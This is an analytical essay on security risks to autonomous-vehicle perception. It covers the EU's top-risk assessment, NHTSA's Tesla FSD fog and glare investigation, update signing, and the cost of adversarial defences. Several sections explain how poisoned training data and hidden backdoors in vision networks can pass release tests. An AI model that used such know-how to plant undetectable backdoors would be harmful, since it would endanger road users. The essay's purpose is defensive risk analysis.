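In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and the copying of models, and judged the exposure and severity of potential attacks without numerical scores. They call for more realistic security evaluations and a better balance among the sensors, attackers and attacks that researchers study. They also want more work on whole systems and on transferability (whether an attack made for one network works on another).

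Unrealistic tests distort estimates of both exposure and severity. An experiment that gives the attacker a copy of the network makes the attack seem easier than it is, because many real attackers would fail to get one. An experiment that only counts fooled frames doesn't show whether the car would crash. Gaps in testing can also make attacks seem less likely than they are. If most researchers attack cameras, a lack of successful radar attacks may only mean that few people have tried.

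Evidence on complete vehicles is scarce. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) is based on 21 highly relevant papers. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on camera-based sensing, rates 35 attack papers for impact and feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434, but its ratings are limited by how realistic those papers' experiments were.

### An EU top risk without a recorded attack

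European governments faced the same shortage of cases when they jointly assessed connected and automated vehicles. Their assessment, *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), came from the NIS Cooperation Group, which consists of the EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is dated 30 January 2026 and appeared on 13 February alongside the Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026).

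National experts identified 107 risks and categorised each by impact and likelihood, giving their reasons. Delegates discussed the results in a workshop and afterwards, and fourteen became top risks. One of these, RS_50, is that an attacker changes the functions of driver assistance or automated driving "through adversarial techniques". It is the only top risk that someone could bring about with a roadside poster. Most of the others involve access to the car's electronics, software, suppliers or charging equipment.

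Top risks needed "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood, the highest combination that any of the 107 risks received. The group regards this as the point where governments might have to act together and nobody can dismiss a risk as too unlikely. But the threshold is relative, because it picks out whatever scored highest. All fourteen top risks have the same two scores, so RS_50 ranks equally with the other thirteen. Outsiders can't tell how often something has to happen to count as "medium", because the scoring method is in an internal document.

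The group says nobody had recorded an attack directly on a car's onboard AI. Its case for RS_50 consists of demonstrations by researchers: the road-sign stickers of 2018, the split-second images of 2020 and the lidar attack of 2025. The experts it consulted considered real attacks plausible, and a successful one, especially on a large scale, could kill people. The group could cite real incidents for charging stations and cloud systems, although the cloud incidents were mainly thefts or accidental losses of data.

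One of the demonstrations casts doubt on the low Irvine score for projections. Researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a manufacturer's autopilot suddenly stopped the car in the middle of the road. An attacker with access to a billboard needs no projector on the street, though getting that access is a separate difficulty.

The group's categories also affect where an attack is counted. The group generally scored risks to the sensors themselves lower, reasoning that a misleading input does harm by causing errors in the system that processes it. A false laser echo aimed at a lidar therefore counts towards RS_50.

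Although RS_50 is a top risk, the group believes that existing approval rules address it if manufacturers apply them properly, because UN Regulation No. 155 requires them to show that they can detect, prevent and monitor manipulated sensor inputs. It considers the risk from suppliers under pressure from hostile governments less well covered. The group's report concentrates on malicious acts, so it ranks adversarial manipulation above most other attacks but doesn't compare it with ordinary causes of perception failure such as fog.

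The group also warns that an attack on a car's onboard AI would be hard to prove or attribute because these systems are so complex. This difficulty affects every later count of attacks.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Ordinary perception failures leave a public record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras.

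NHTSA opened its investigation into Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024, after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. It knew of three other incidents at the time, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

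Accounts of the nine crashes differ on how many caused injuries. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) reports that one was fatal and two caused injuries, and that NHTSA was examining six more. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports one fatal crash and one with an injury. It also says that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned FSD's poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

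FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is degraded and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the glare, fog or dust or gave no warning until just before impact. In several, it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In ISO 21448 terms, the glare, fog or dust is the triggering condition, and FSD's two functional insufficiencies are its poor perception in those conditions and its failure to detect that its view is degraded.

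Tesla updated the warning function after the pedestrian's death, but a later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. So at least this ordinary failure still needs engineering work, and the team knows which conditions to test.

### Nine crashes and no recorded attacks

Nine crashes and no attacks are counts of different things, so comparing them does not give a clear result. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about 2.8 per million vehicles, but this is not the rate at which FSD fails in fog. Some owners may seldom use FSD, and nobody has published how far these cars drove with it engaged in poor visibility. The nine crashes also exclude failures that a driver corrected in time.

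The regulator selected these crashes because they all happened in poor visibility, and investigators looking into glare would not necessarily find a patterned sticker. The EU group's count of zero covers only attacks that somebody recognised and recorded, whether or not they ended in a crash. A fair comparison would need the number of attempts and the number of cars that passed each one.

The FSD count does not apply to robotaxis either, because they have no driver to intervene and usually operate in a limited area. A robotaxi fleet could pass the same sticker on a busy route many times a day, but it could also pass a confusing sign that nobody had tampered with many times a day.

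By a rough calculation, stickers on ten stop signs could match the nine crashes in less than a month. Suppose a car relies on its camera to stop at signs, a sticker makes it miss the sign one time in 15, as in the tests on production cars, and one missed sign in 200 leads to a crash. A stickered sign then causes one crash per 3,000 approaches on average, so nine crashes take 27,000 approaches. If 100 such cars pass each of the ten signs every day, that takes 27 days.

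The estimate assumes more success for the attacker than the evidence supports. No test has yet shown a sticker making a production car drive through a junction, and investigators would probably remove a sticker after the first crash or two, whereas fog recurs. Still, a handful of determined people could in principle cause as many crashes as the investigation has found. The comparison depends mostly on whether such people exist, and there is less evidence about that than about any other factor.

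### Rare or unnoticed

One reading of the empty record is that attacks are rare. How strongly the record supports this depends on how often somebody would notice an attack. Let λ be the expected number of attacks over some period and *q* the chance that somebody recognises and records any one of them. If attacks occur independently, the chance of an empty record is

e^(−λ*q*).

The probability of an empty record falls below 5% once λ*q* exceeds about 3, so an empty record is good evidence that there were no more than roughly 3/*q* attacks. That limit is six if people notice half of all attacks, and 300 if they notice one in a hundred.

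The chance that someone notices an attack depends on its type. A sticker stays on the sign, affects every passing car with the same vulnerability, and may appear in images the cars save. A projection or a laser leaves nothing at the scene. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore better evidence against the use of stickers, which the Irvine ranking puts near the top, than against the use of projections, which it puts at the bottom. Posters are harder to judge, because one that looks like an advertisement could hang beside a road for weeks without anyone connecting it with sudden braking.

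Manufacturers may also miss many crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting. A company that struggles to find all the crashes in which its system was driving is unlikely to identify the few caused by a printed pattern. These limitations also mean that the true number of ordinary crashes may be higher than nine.

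The opposite reading is that attacks happen and go unnoticed. This is possible given the EU group's warning about proof, but an empty record can't be evidence for it, because an empty record is certain if there are no attacks and can't be more likely if there are some. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that someone has carried out 100 hidden attacks, each with a 1% chance of coming to light, and otherwise expects none. If the attacks took place, the chance of an empty record is about 37%, so by Bayes' rule the assessor should lower the 10% to about 4%. If the attacks could never come to light, the estimate would stay at 10%.

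The absence of reported attacks would be stronger evidence that attacks are rare if manufacturers looked for them. They can save images whenever a car brakes for no apparent reason or misses a sign that is on the map, search for failures that recur at one place in clear weather, and send someone to inspect the site. If this raised the chance of noticing an attack from one in a hundred to one in two, and there were still no reported attacks, the upper limit on the number that had occurred would fall from 300 to six.

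## Attacks that reach many vehicles through updates and shared models

An adversarial sticker affects only the cars that pass it, but a manufacturer can send a new perception network to every car of a model within days. An attacker who corrupts that update can remotely affect the whole fleet, as can one who corrupts the network before release, for instance by adding manipulated images to the training data. A roadside pattern can also threaten many cars, because every car of a model runs the same network and a pattern that fools one car may fool the rest.

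Digital signatures protect a finished update well, but they do little against corruption that happens before the manufacturer signs it and nothing against an adversarial pattern placed beside the road.

### From training data to a signed file

Suppose a manufacturer collects new images to help its cars recognise electric scooters more reliably, and pays an outside company to label them. Access control limits who can change the dataset, and a signed list of files reveals later changes. But a labeller with legitimate access can enter false labels before the list is signed, and the list will not reveal them.

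Training software turns the data into weights, often starting from an existing network to save computing time. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to corrupt this step: someone shares a pretrained network that already contains a backdoor, an insider tampers with the training, or malware on the training computers tampers with it. Access control makes it harder for insiders or malware to tamper with the training. A signature on the pretrained network shows who published it, but this helps only if the publisher is honest and careful.

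The team then tests the new network, and the manufacturer signs it. To do this, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one bit changes, and combines it with a secret key. The car holds the matching public key. If *w* stands for the weights, *H*(*w*) for their hash, *s* for the signature and *k* for the public key, the car accepts the file when

Verify(*k*, *H*(*w*), *s*) = true.

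The signature check uses only the bytes in the file and doesn't test what the network outputs for the images it receives on the road, which is what safety depends on. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the secret key approved exactly these weights, but not that the weights are safe. If a network learned a backdoor from poisoned data before it was signed, it passes the check just as a clean one would.

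### Delivery and installation under Uptane

Uptane is a framework for securing software updates sent from the manufacturer's servers to a car's electronic control units (ECUs), the computers that run functions such as braking. It is designed for attackers who may intercept traffic, take over a server or control one ECU. It is meant to ensure that an attacker has to break at least two parts of the update system to get malicious software into a car.

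The design uses two servers. The Image repository holds the software files and signed information about them. The Director repository uses an inventory of the manufacturer's cars to sign instructions about which files each car should install. Because the car's main update computer checks the signatures from both, an attacker who controls only the Director can choose among genuine files but cannot add a new one. Controlling only the Image repository does not let an attacker order a car to install anything.

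On each server, separate roles sign the cryptographic keys, the hash of each file, the list of files that belong to one release, and a notice of whether anything new is available. These signatures address attacks that need no forged software at all:

- In a rollback attack, the car installs an older genuine version, perhaps one that a published sticker is known to fool.
- In a freeze attack, the car keeps receiving an old update and never gets the repair.
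- In a mix-and-match attack, the car installs genuine files that do not work together. If the new network uses code 7 for cyclists and the old planner reads 7 as a traffic cone, both files are valid and the car is dangerous.

Protection against rollback attacks can block a legitimate repair. If a new network performs badly, the manufacturer will want to restore the old one, but cars that refuse older versions will reject it. The manufacturer can solve this by re-releasing the old weights under a higher version number. Some ECUs also lack the storage to reverse a bad update.

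Uptane explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build and package the software, so a network poisoned during training is outside its scope. It does let a manufacturer require several parties to sign the same file. For example, a perception team and an independent test team could both have to approve each network, which would stop a lone insider at the signing stage but not a backdoor that both teams' tests miss.

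An attacker can still tamper with a network after it is installed. George Mason University (2025) describes research in which changing a single bit of a network's weights adds a backdoor while the system otherwise works as usual. Networks typically store each weight in 32 bits, and in the common format flipping one bit can double a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. A car that checks the hash of its weight file at every start will detect a change to the stored file but can miss a later change in working memory. To attack a fleet this way, someone would first have to get into each car's computer.

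### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 22 January 2021, requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing software updates, which authorities must reassess at least every three years. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect and any effect on approved systems. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update "has undergone and successfully passed verification and validation procedures".

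The car also has to meet requirements for updates. Intecs Solutions (2021) lists a protected delivery mechanism, checks that the update is authentic and complete, and enough power to carry it out. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the car maker Stellantis, includes the ability to restore the previous version after a failed update. This ability helps if the power fails during an update, but not if a backdoored network installs correctly, because the car has no sign that anything failed.

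Experts told the NIS Cooperation Group that manufacturers verify the content of their own updates. For a perception network, this is the main weakness. The group concluded that the existing rules, if manufacturers apply them properly, should deal with an outsider who manipulates an update (RS_82, one of its fourteen top risks), but it did not think they deal adequately with a manufacturer that deliberately sends a malicious one. The law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026) similarly argues that regulators did not design the UN rules for sophisticated supply-chain threats.

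Governments are still deciding how authorities should divide certification and approval. In March 2026, Germany reported that assessment and enforcement problems had arisen when one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another approved the vehicle, and it proposed that a single authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, according to the documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A single authority would make responsibility clearer, but it would still need a way to test a network for hidden behaviour.

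### Backdoors that pass the release tests

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* argues that ordinary poisoning, which makes a network perform worse, is likely to fail because the manufacturer will notice the poor test results. It treats backdoors as the more realistic threat. Its authors knew of no real incident of either kind.

The traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets* (2017) illustrate why a backdoor can survive testing. The researchers added mislabeled pictures of signs to the training data, each with a mark about the size of a Post-it note. In the trained network, some groups of neurons responded only when the mark was present, while the other neurons behaved as before.

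Larger test sets help little. Suppose the chosen mark appears by chance in one road image in a million. A test set of 100,000 images then has only about a 10% chance of containing it. If it does, the mark causes one wrong answer among 100,000, which nobody is likely to investigate.

Oygenblik and colleagues' attack, VillainNet, hides a backdoor in a SuperNet, a network that changes its structure while running. A SuperNet contains a huge number of smaller subnetworks that share weights. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. Ordinary poisoning spreads through the shared weights, so a tester can find it by examining any one subnetwork. VillainNet confines the backdoor almost entirely to one chosen subnetwork and leaves it dormant in the others.

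The researchers report that the attack succeeds about 99% of the time when the chosen subnetwork is active, a rate comparable to that of ordinary backdoors. On traffic signs, the success rate ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the type of SuperNet and the chosen subnetwork. Accuracy on unmarked signs stayed between about 94% and 96%. A tester who picked subnetworks at random would need 66 attempts on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the best-hidden version, compared with one attempt for an ordinary backdoor.

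A tester who stops after 66 attempts, the average needed to find the backdoor, would still miss it more than a third of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 200 random attempts. But if the car's software can select only 20 subnetworks, the tester can cover every one that could affect the car by testing those 20, even if billions of others exist.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* goes well beyond these results. It says that VillainNet gives attackers control of the vehicle and can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. The experiments tested two kinds of SuperNet on two image datasets, one of them made up of traffic signs, and did not use a vehicle. Making a network misread a sign does not give an attacker control of the steering. In the experiments, the backdoor also required a coloured square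 in the image, so a storm alone would not have triggered it.

### Suppliers under pressure

Four of the NIS Cooperation Group's top risks involve tampering before release or by a supplier. A hostile government could alter an automated driving function during training so that the function behaves unexpectedly in specific situations abroad (RS_51). It could also pressure a vehicle manufacturer (RS_17) or a major parts supplier (RS_20) to install hidden malicious hardware or software. The fourth risk is a backdoor in an open-source library that many vehicle operating systems use (RS_98).

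RS_51 is the closest of these to a backdoor in a perception network. The trigger could be a sign design that exists in only one country, so tests on roads elsewhere would never include it. The group considers the risk very complex to assess. It expects commercial and legal pressure to deter most manufacturers from planting a backdoor, since discovery would ruin their reputation. It does not expect this pressure to protect a company that its own government can coerce.

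The group cites existing remote controls as evidence. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine. In 2025, a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that allowed the manufacturer to stop its buses or make them unusable. Both cases show that a manufacturer can interfere with vehicles after selling them. Neither involved a network corrupted during training, so they are better evidence for the two risks about pressure on suppliers than for RS_51.

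A shared supplier can also spread a weakness across brands. If three manufacturers buy the same perception network, a backdoor in it reaches all three fleets, even if each company signs its own updates and protects its own keys. The group recommends that governments promote the use of several suppliers. This would limit how many cars one corrupt network could reach, but it would not necessarily make attacks rarer, because attackers would have more companies to choose from. The group also recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for systems that receive remote updates.

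### One pattern on many cars

If every car of a model runs the same weights, an attacker has to compute a roadside pattern only once. But the cars do not receive identical images, because their cameras differ slightly in alignment and dirt, and they pass the pattern at different speeds and times of day. Some cars may also have missed the latest update and be running different weights.

In the production-car tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, most patterns failed on networks they were not designed for. The researchers tested only one car of each model, so their results do not show how well a pattern carries over between cars of the same model. To measure the risk to a fleet, they would have had to test several cars of the same model, with different software versions and in different weather.

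The pattern can also affect only cars that drive past it. Suppose 100 cars of one model pass a stickered sign each day, 60% of them run a vulnerable version, and the sticker works on half of those. It then fools 30 cars a day. To fool cars 100,000 times would take about 3,300 such signs for a day, or one sign for about nine years, whereas a corrupted update could affect 100,000 cars without any stickers.

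A backdoor in a perception network often has the same limit, even if an update puts it into every car. A network that receives only camera images has no clock or radio link, so an attacker can't trigger the backdoor at a set time or by remote signal. If the trigger is a mark on a sign, the network fails only in cars that pass a marked sign. To make the whole fleet fail at a chosen moment, the attacker would need a trigger that appears everywhere at once, or other malicious software in the cars.

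### Ten failures a year, or 100,000 at once

In the earlier example, each of the fleet's *N* = 100,000 cars has a *p* = 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure in a year. The expected number of failures is *Np* = 10 a year whether the cars fail independently or together, but the actual number varies far more from year to year if they fail together.

Let β be the share of each car's risk that comes from a common cause, which hits every car. The variance of the yearly total is approximately

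*N*(1 − β)*p* + *N*²β*p*.

The variance from independent failures grows in proportion to fleet size, while the variance from the shared cause grows with the square of fleet size.

| Share of risk from a common cause | Mean failures a year | Standard deviation | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | Usually 4 to 16 failures |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | Usually 4 to 16, with a one in a million chance of 100,000 |
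| All | 10 | 1,000 | None in most years, with a one in 10,000 chance of 100,000 |

Even if only 1% of the risk has a shared cause, the standard deviation is about 30 times as large as without one. Yet the manufacturer would probably not notice, because an ordinary year looks the same with or without that 1%. If all the risk were shared, the chance of seeing no failures in ten years would still be 99.9%. A manufacturer can estimate the rate of independent failures from a few years of driving, but it can learn almost nothing about a rare shared cause from a clean record. It has to estimate that risk by examining who can change the network and what would stop them.

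By the same arithmetic, scale can add only so much to the case for working on attacks. Suppose society regards 100,000 simultaneous failures as three times as bad as the same number spread over many years. The shared cause then deserves as much weight as 30 independent failures a year instead of ten. That is a substantial increase, but overestimating the chance of an attack tenfold would distort the weight more.

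Manufacturers can reduce the spread by sending an update to a small group first. Suppose a corrupt update would make every car that receives it fail, the first group contains 1,000 cars, and the manufacturer stops the release nine times out of ten because of problems in that group. The expected number of failures falls from 10 to about 1.1 a year, and the standard deviation from 1,000 to about 316. This works only if the problem appears in the first group, so it gives no protection against a backdoor that stays dormant until after the full release.

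### Whether someone who controls updates would target perception

An attacker who can send software to a fleet can interfere with its brakes directly and doesn't need to make the cars misread a sign. Miller and Valasek's 2015 attack supports this objection. They gained remote access to an unmodified vehicle and manipulated its transmission, steering and brakes without touching a perception network. The NIS Cooperation Group says that their work led the manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles. The recall shows how many cars one weakness can expose.

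The objection is weaker when the attacker has less access. Someone at a labelling company can alter training images but cannot send brake commands, and the publisher of a free pretrained network may have no access to any car. For such attackers, a backdoor in the perception network may be the only way to attack the fleet.

An attacker with full access might also prefer a perception backdoor because it is harder to find than tampered brake software. Reviewers can read brake software line by line and may notice an instruction that ignores the pedal, but they cannot check millions of weights this way. After a crash, a missed sign could also pass for an ordinary perception error, which would suit a government that wants to deny involvement. However, the attacker has less control, since they have to wait for the trigger to appear and for the car's other safeguards to fail. A perception backdoor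 is therefore more useful for causing a deniable crash at a chosen place than for stopping a fleet.

Remote updates also let a manufacturer repair many cars quickly. It may be able to replace a backdoored network in most of its cars within a week of discovering the backdoor, whereas a recall that requires a workshop visit can take months. But someone has to discover the backdoor first, some cars stay offline for long periods, and a freeze attack can stop cars from receiving the repair.

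Software updates can also spread unintentional faults to many vehicles. In October 2021, Tesla sent a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software to selected drivers, and some cars gave false collision warnings or braked without cause. In its recall report to NHTSA, which covers 11,704 vehicles, Tesla attributed the problem to a communication fault between two chips that could make the software misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles. Drivers complained within hours. Tesla halted the release, returned some cars to the previous version, and sent a corrected one within about two days. It knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

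The limited release kept the fault out of most of Tesla's cars, and Tesla repaired the affected ones through the same update system that had spread it. Both measures worked because drivers noticed the fault in ordinary driving. The same measures would work equally well against a crude malicious update. Drivers would not notice a dormant backdoor, so to find one before release, the manufacturer would have to search for it in the network or check where the training data and pretrained weights came from.

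## What defence costs in ordinary driving

A car may drive for years without passing an adversarial pattern, but it runs its perception network on every frame. A defence that makes the network slightly worse therefore does so on every journey, while its benefit depends on how often somebody attacks.

Manufacturers can harden the network itself, usually by training it on attacked images, or they can add filters, attack detectors, extra sensors and plausibility checks around it. Hardening adds no computation in the car, but it changes how the network handles every image, so the manufacturer has to repeat all its tests, including those for night and rain. A check outside the network can leave the output alone until something looks wrong, but it takes computing time and sometimes reacts when nothing is wrong.

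### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst error that an attacker could cause within the permitted size of change. As Chen, Wang and colleagues give it in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the objective is

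min over θ of E[ max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where *y* is the correct answer for image *x* and E is the average over the training data.

In each round of training, the software first attacks the network by changing the pixels of a batch of images over a few steps to increase the error. It then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images. Every attack step needs its own pass through the network, so three steps make training take roughly four times as much computation. Developers can also train on the unaltered images. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the error on the clean image to λ times the worst error on the attacked one. A larger λ makes errors under attack count for more.

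The best-known argument that adversarial defence must reduce accuracy comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019). In a version of its example with simple numbers, a network has to tell two classes apart using 101 measurements. One measurement indicates the right class 95% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. The other 100 are weak, each averaging +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random scatter of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak measurements cancels most of the scatter and gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

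An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.6 turns each +0.3 into −0.3, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A network trained against this attacker has to rely on the one strong measurement, so it is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. It loses almost five percentage points of nominal accuracy, which more training data would not recover. The weak measurements are like the fine texture on a stop sign, which helps the network on ordinary roads but is easy to disturb.

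The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be inevitable for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a 2020 paper by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, found that in several standard image datasets, pictures of different classes lie more than twice as far apart as the largest change researchers usually allow an attacker. A network could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on those datasets, and the paper attributed the loss of accuracy to current training methods. If this is right, better methods could remove the loss, but a manufacturer choosing a network today still has to accept it.

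### What the loss amounts to on street scenes

Song and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, DeepLabv3 and PSPNet, to label every pixel in Cityscapes street scenes. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, expressed as a percentage. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The results are then averaged over the classes. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and used 20 steps to search for the most harmful change.

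| Training | DeepLabv3, clean | DeepLabv3, attacked | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1 | 1.5 | 59.2 | 2.8 |
| Standard attack, 3 steps | 52.6 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 14.1 |
| Standard attack, 7 steps | 46.7 | 21.9 | 49.6 | 20.7 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.4 | 21.0 | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.9 | 25.4 | 51.6 | 21.4 |

EroSeg, the researchers' own attack, starts with the pixels the network is least sure about and spreads to the rest. Networks trained with it lost less accuracy on clean images and were more robust than networks trained with the standard attack, which fits the view that the training method causes part of the loss. Still, every hardened network in the table lost about 6 to 14 points on clean images.

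With three-step EroSeg training, DeepLabv3 lost 6.7 points on clean images and gained 19.5 on attacked ones. The EroSeg-trained network has a better average over all frames only if more than 26% of them are attacked. Errors under attack may deserve more weight, because an attacker can choose a dangerous junction. But even if each counts a thousand times as much as an error on a clean frame, the break-even point is about one attacked frame in 2,900, or more than a second of attack per hour of driving.

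The 19.5-point gain may also matter less than its size suggests, because a network that scores 21% is far too poor to use for driving. The same network scored 30.5% under ten attack steps and 21% under 20, so more steps would probably lower its score further.

This attack also alters the digital image directly, which somebody beside the road can't do. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, points out that an attacker with access to the camera frames doesn't need to keep the changes small. He considers small pixel changes more useful for studying and improving safety than as a concrete security threat. A manufacturer worried about stickers would therefore give up accuracy for protection against a different attack.

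Some earlier hardened segmentation networks seemed to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) retested several of them with stronger attacks. Most matched ordinary networks on clean images but had no robustness to these attacks. The share of attacked images in the training mattered most. If a supplier offers robustness with no loss of accuracy, an engineer should first ask which attack the supplier used to measure it.

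Losses in object detection look smaller. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of the YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches and tested it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. After this training, the detector found 50.3% of the labelled objects, down from 51.5%, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. They also report that such training does not carry over well to attacks missing from the training data.

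*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that all the adversarial training schemes it reviews lowered accuracy. It rates an alternative called RobustDet higher. This detector changes its weights depending on whether an image seems to be attacked, but it still scored at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on genuine ones.

### Filtering the image

A filter alters the image before it reaches the network and is meant to destroy the adversarial pattern while preserving the road scene. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that filters and adversarial training generally reduce accuracy on clean images and slow the network down. Wu and colleagues' measurements support this for filters, but they found that adversarial training added no processing time in the car.

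The table gives their results on unattacked COCO photographs. Average precision combines missed objects and false detections into one score, and a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The undefended network takes about 15 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The other times are calculated from the measured ratios.

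| Defence | Average precision (%) | Objects found (%) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 51.5 | 15 ms |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 53.9 | 50.3 | 15 ms |
| Smoothing sharp textures (LGS) | 47.2 | 43.6 | 16 ms |
| JPEG compression | 53.7 | 49.2 | 100 ms |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 55.8 | 51.3 | 84 ms |
| Masking parts of the image in turn (ObjectSeeker) | 55.7 | 52.0 | 1.4 s |
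| Ten random variants of the network (AdROD-I) | 54.1 | 50.8 | 0.2 s |

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) blurs areas where brightness changes sharply, because many patches have a busy, fine texture. It also blurs the sharp edges of sign lettering and distant pedestrians, and the network found 15% fewer objects. Segment-and-complete (SAC) uses a second network to find the patch, which preserves accuracy but takes more than five times as long. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so on this computer the car would have to skip frames. The JPEG figure mostly reflects compression on a general-purpose processor, and dedicated hardware would be faster.

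Knowing the filter helps an attacker considerably. Wu and colleagues report that a smooth pattern gets past LGS and a realistic-looking patch with an irregular outline gets past SAC, which is designed mainly for square patches with fine texture. Both patterns are as easy to print as the ones the filters stop.

A filter can also help one function and harm another. Chen and colleagues tested three filters on a YOLO stop-sign detector and on the network that openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood raised the stop-sign detector's average precision from 73% to 85% against a simple one-step attack. The results for distance were much less encouraging. The table shows the average error in metres, relative to the network's estimate on the clean image.

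| Filter | Strong attack, vehicle within 20 m | Strong attack, vehicle at 60–80 m | Random noise, vehicle within 20 m | Random noise, vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Median | 25.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | 4.5 | −24.2 |

Randomisation, such as random resizing and padding, removed most of the attack's effect on nearby vehicles. But when the image contained harmless random noise instead of an attack, the estimate for distant vehicles was off by 24 metres, compared with 0.1 metres for the unfiltered network. A motorway driver would have that error all day, even if no attack ever came.

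### Hiding the defence in random numbers

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes how impressive a defence can look before anyone attacks it specifically. Defensive distillation, an early training method, cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to below 0.5%. It made the measured sensitivity of the network's error to each pixel about 10³⁰ times smaller, which left the attack software with almost nothing to guide it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated the defence with attacks that didn't depend on those tiny values. According to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, many defences provide "a false sense of security" because they prevent specific attacks but leave the general weakness in place.

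AdROD is a defence designed to withstand attackers who know about it. For each frame, it uses random numbers to generate up to ten variants of the detector, and shuffles small blocks of pixels differently for each variant. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design except the random numbers, so a printed pattern has to work on variants that did not exist when the attacker computed the pattern.

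The protection depends on how the car combines the variants. In one test, an attack fooled the ordinary detector in 73% of frames. When the system kept every object that any variant reported, the attack succeeded in only about 20%. But average precision on clean photographs also fell, from 56.2% to 42.4%, partly because the system kept every variant's false detections. A more selective rule, which keeps doubtful objects only if the variants disagree strongly about them, brought precision back to 54.1%. With all ten variants running, the computer still processed only 5.4 frames a second.

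### Guarantees against patches

ObjectSeeker, the slowest defence in the table, is also the only one with a proof. It masks different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each masked version. If the patch is small enough, at least one mask covers it completely, and the detector's output for that version cannot depend on what the attacker printed. If the detector finds the pedestrian in that version, no patch of that size in that place can hide the pedestrian, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

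The guarantee does not cover larger patterns, a projection over a whole sign, or a pedestrian the detector can't find in the masked image. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changes, but the defence needs almost a hundred times as much computing time. One frame would take 1.4 seconds on the Jetson, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time.

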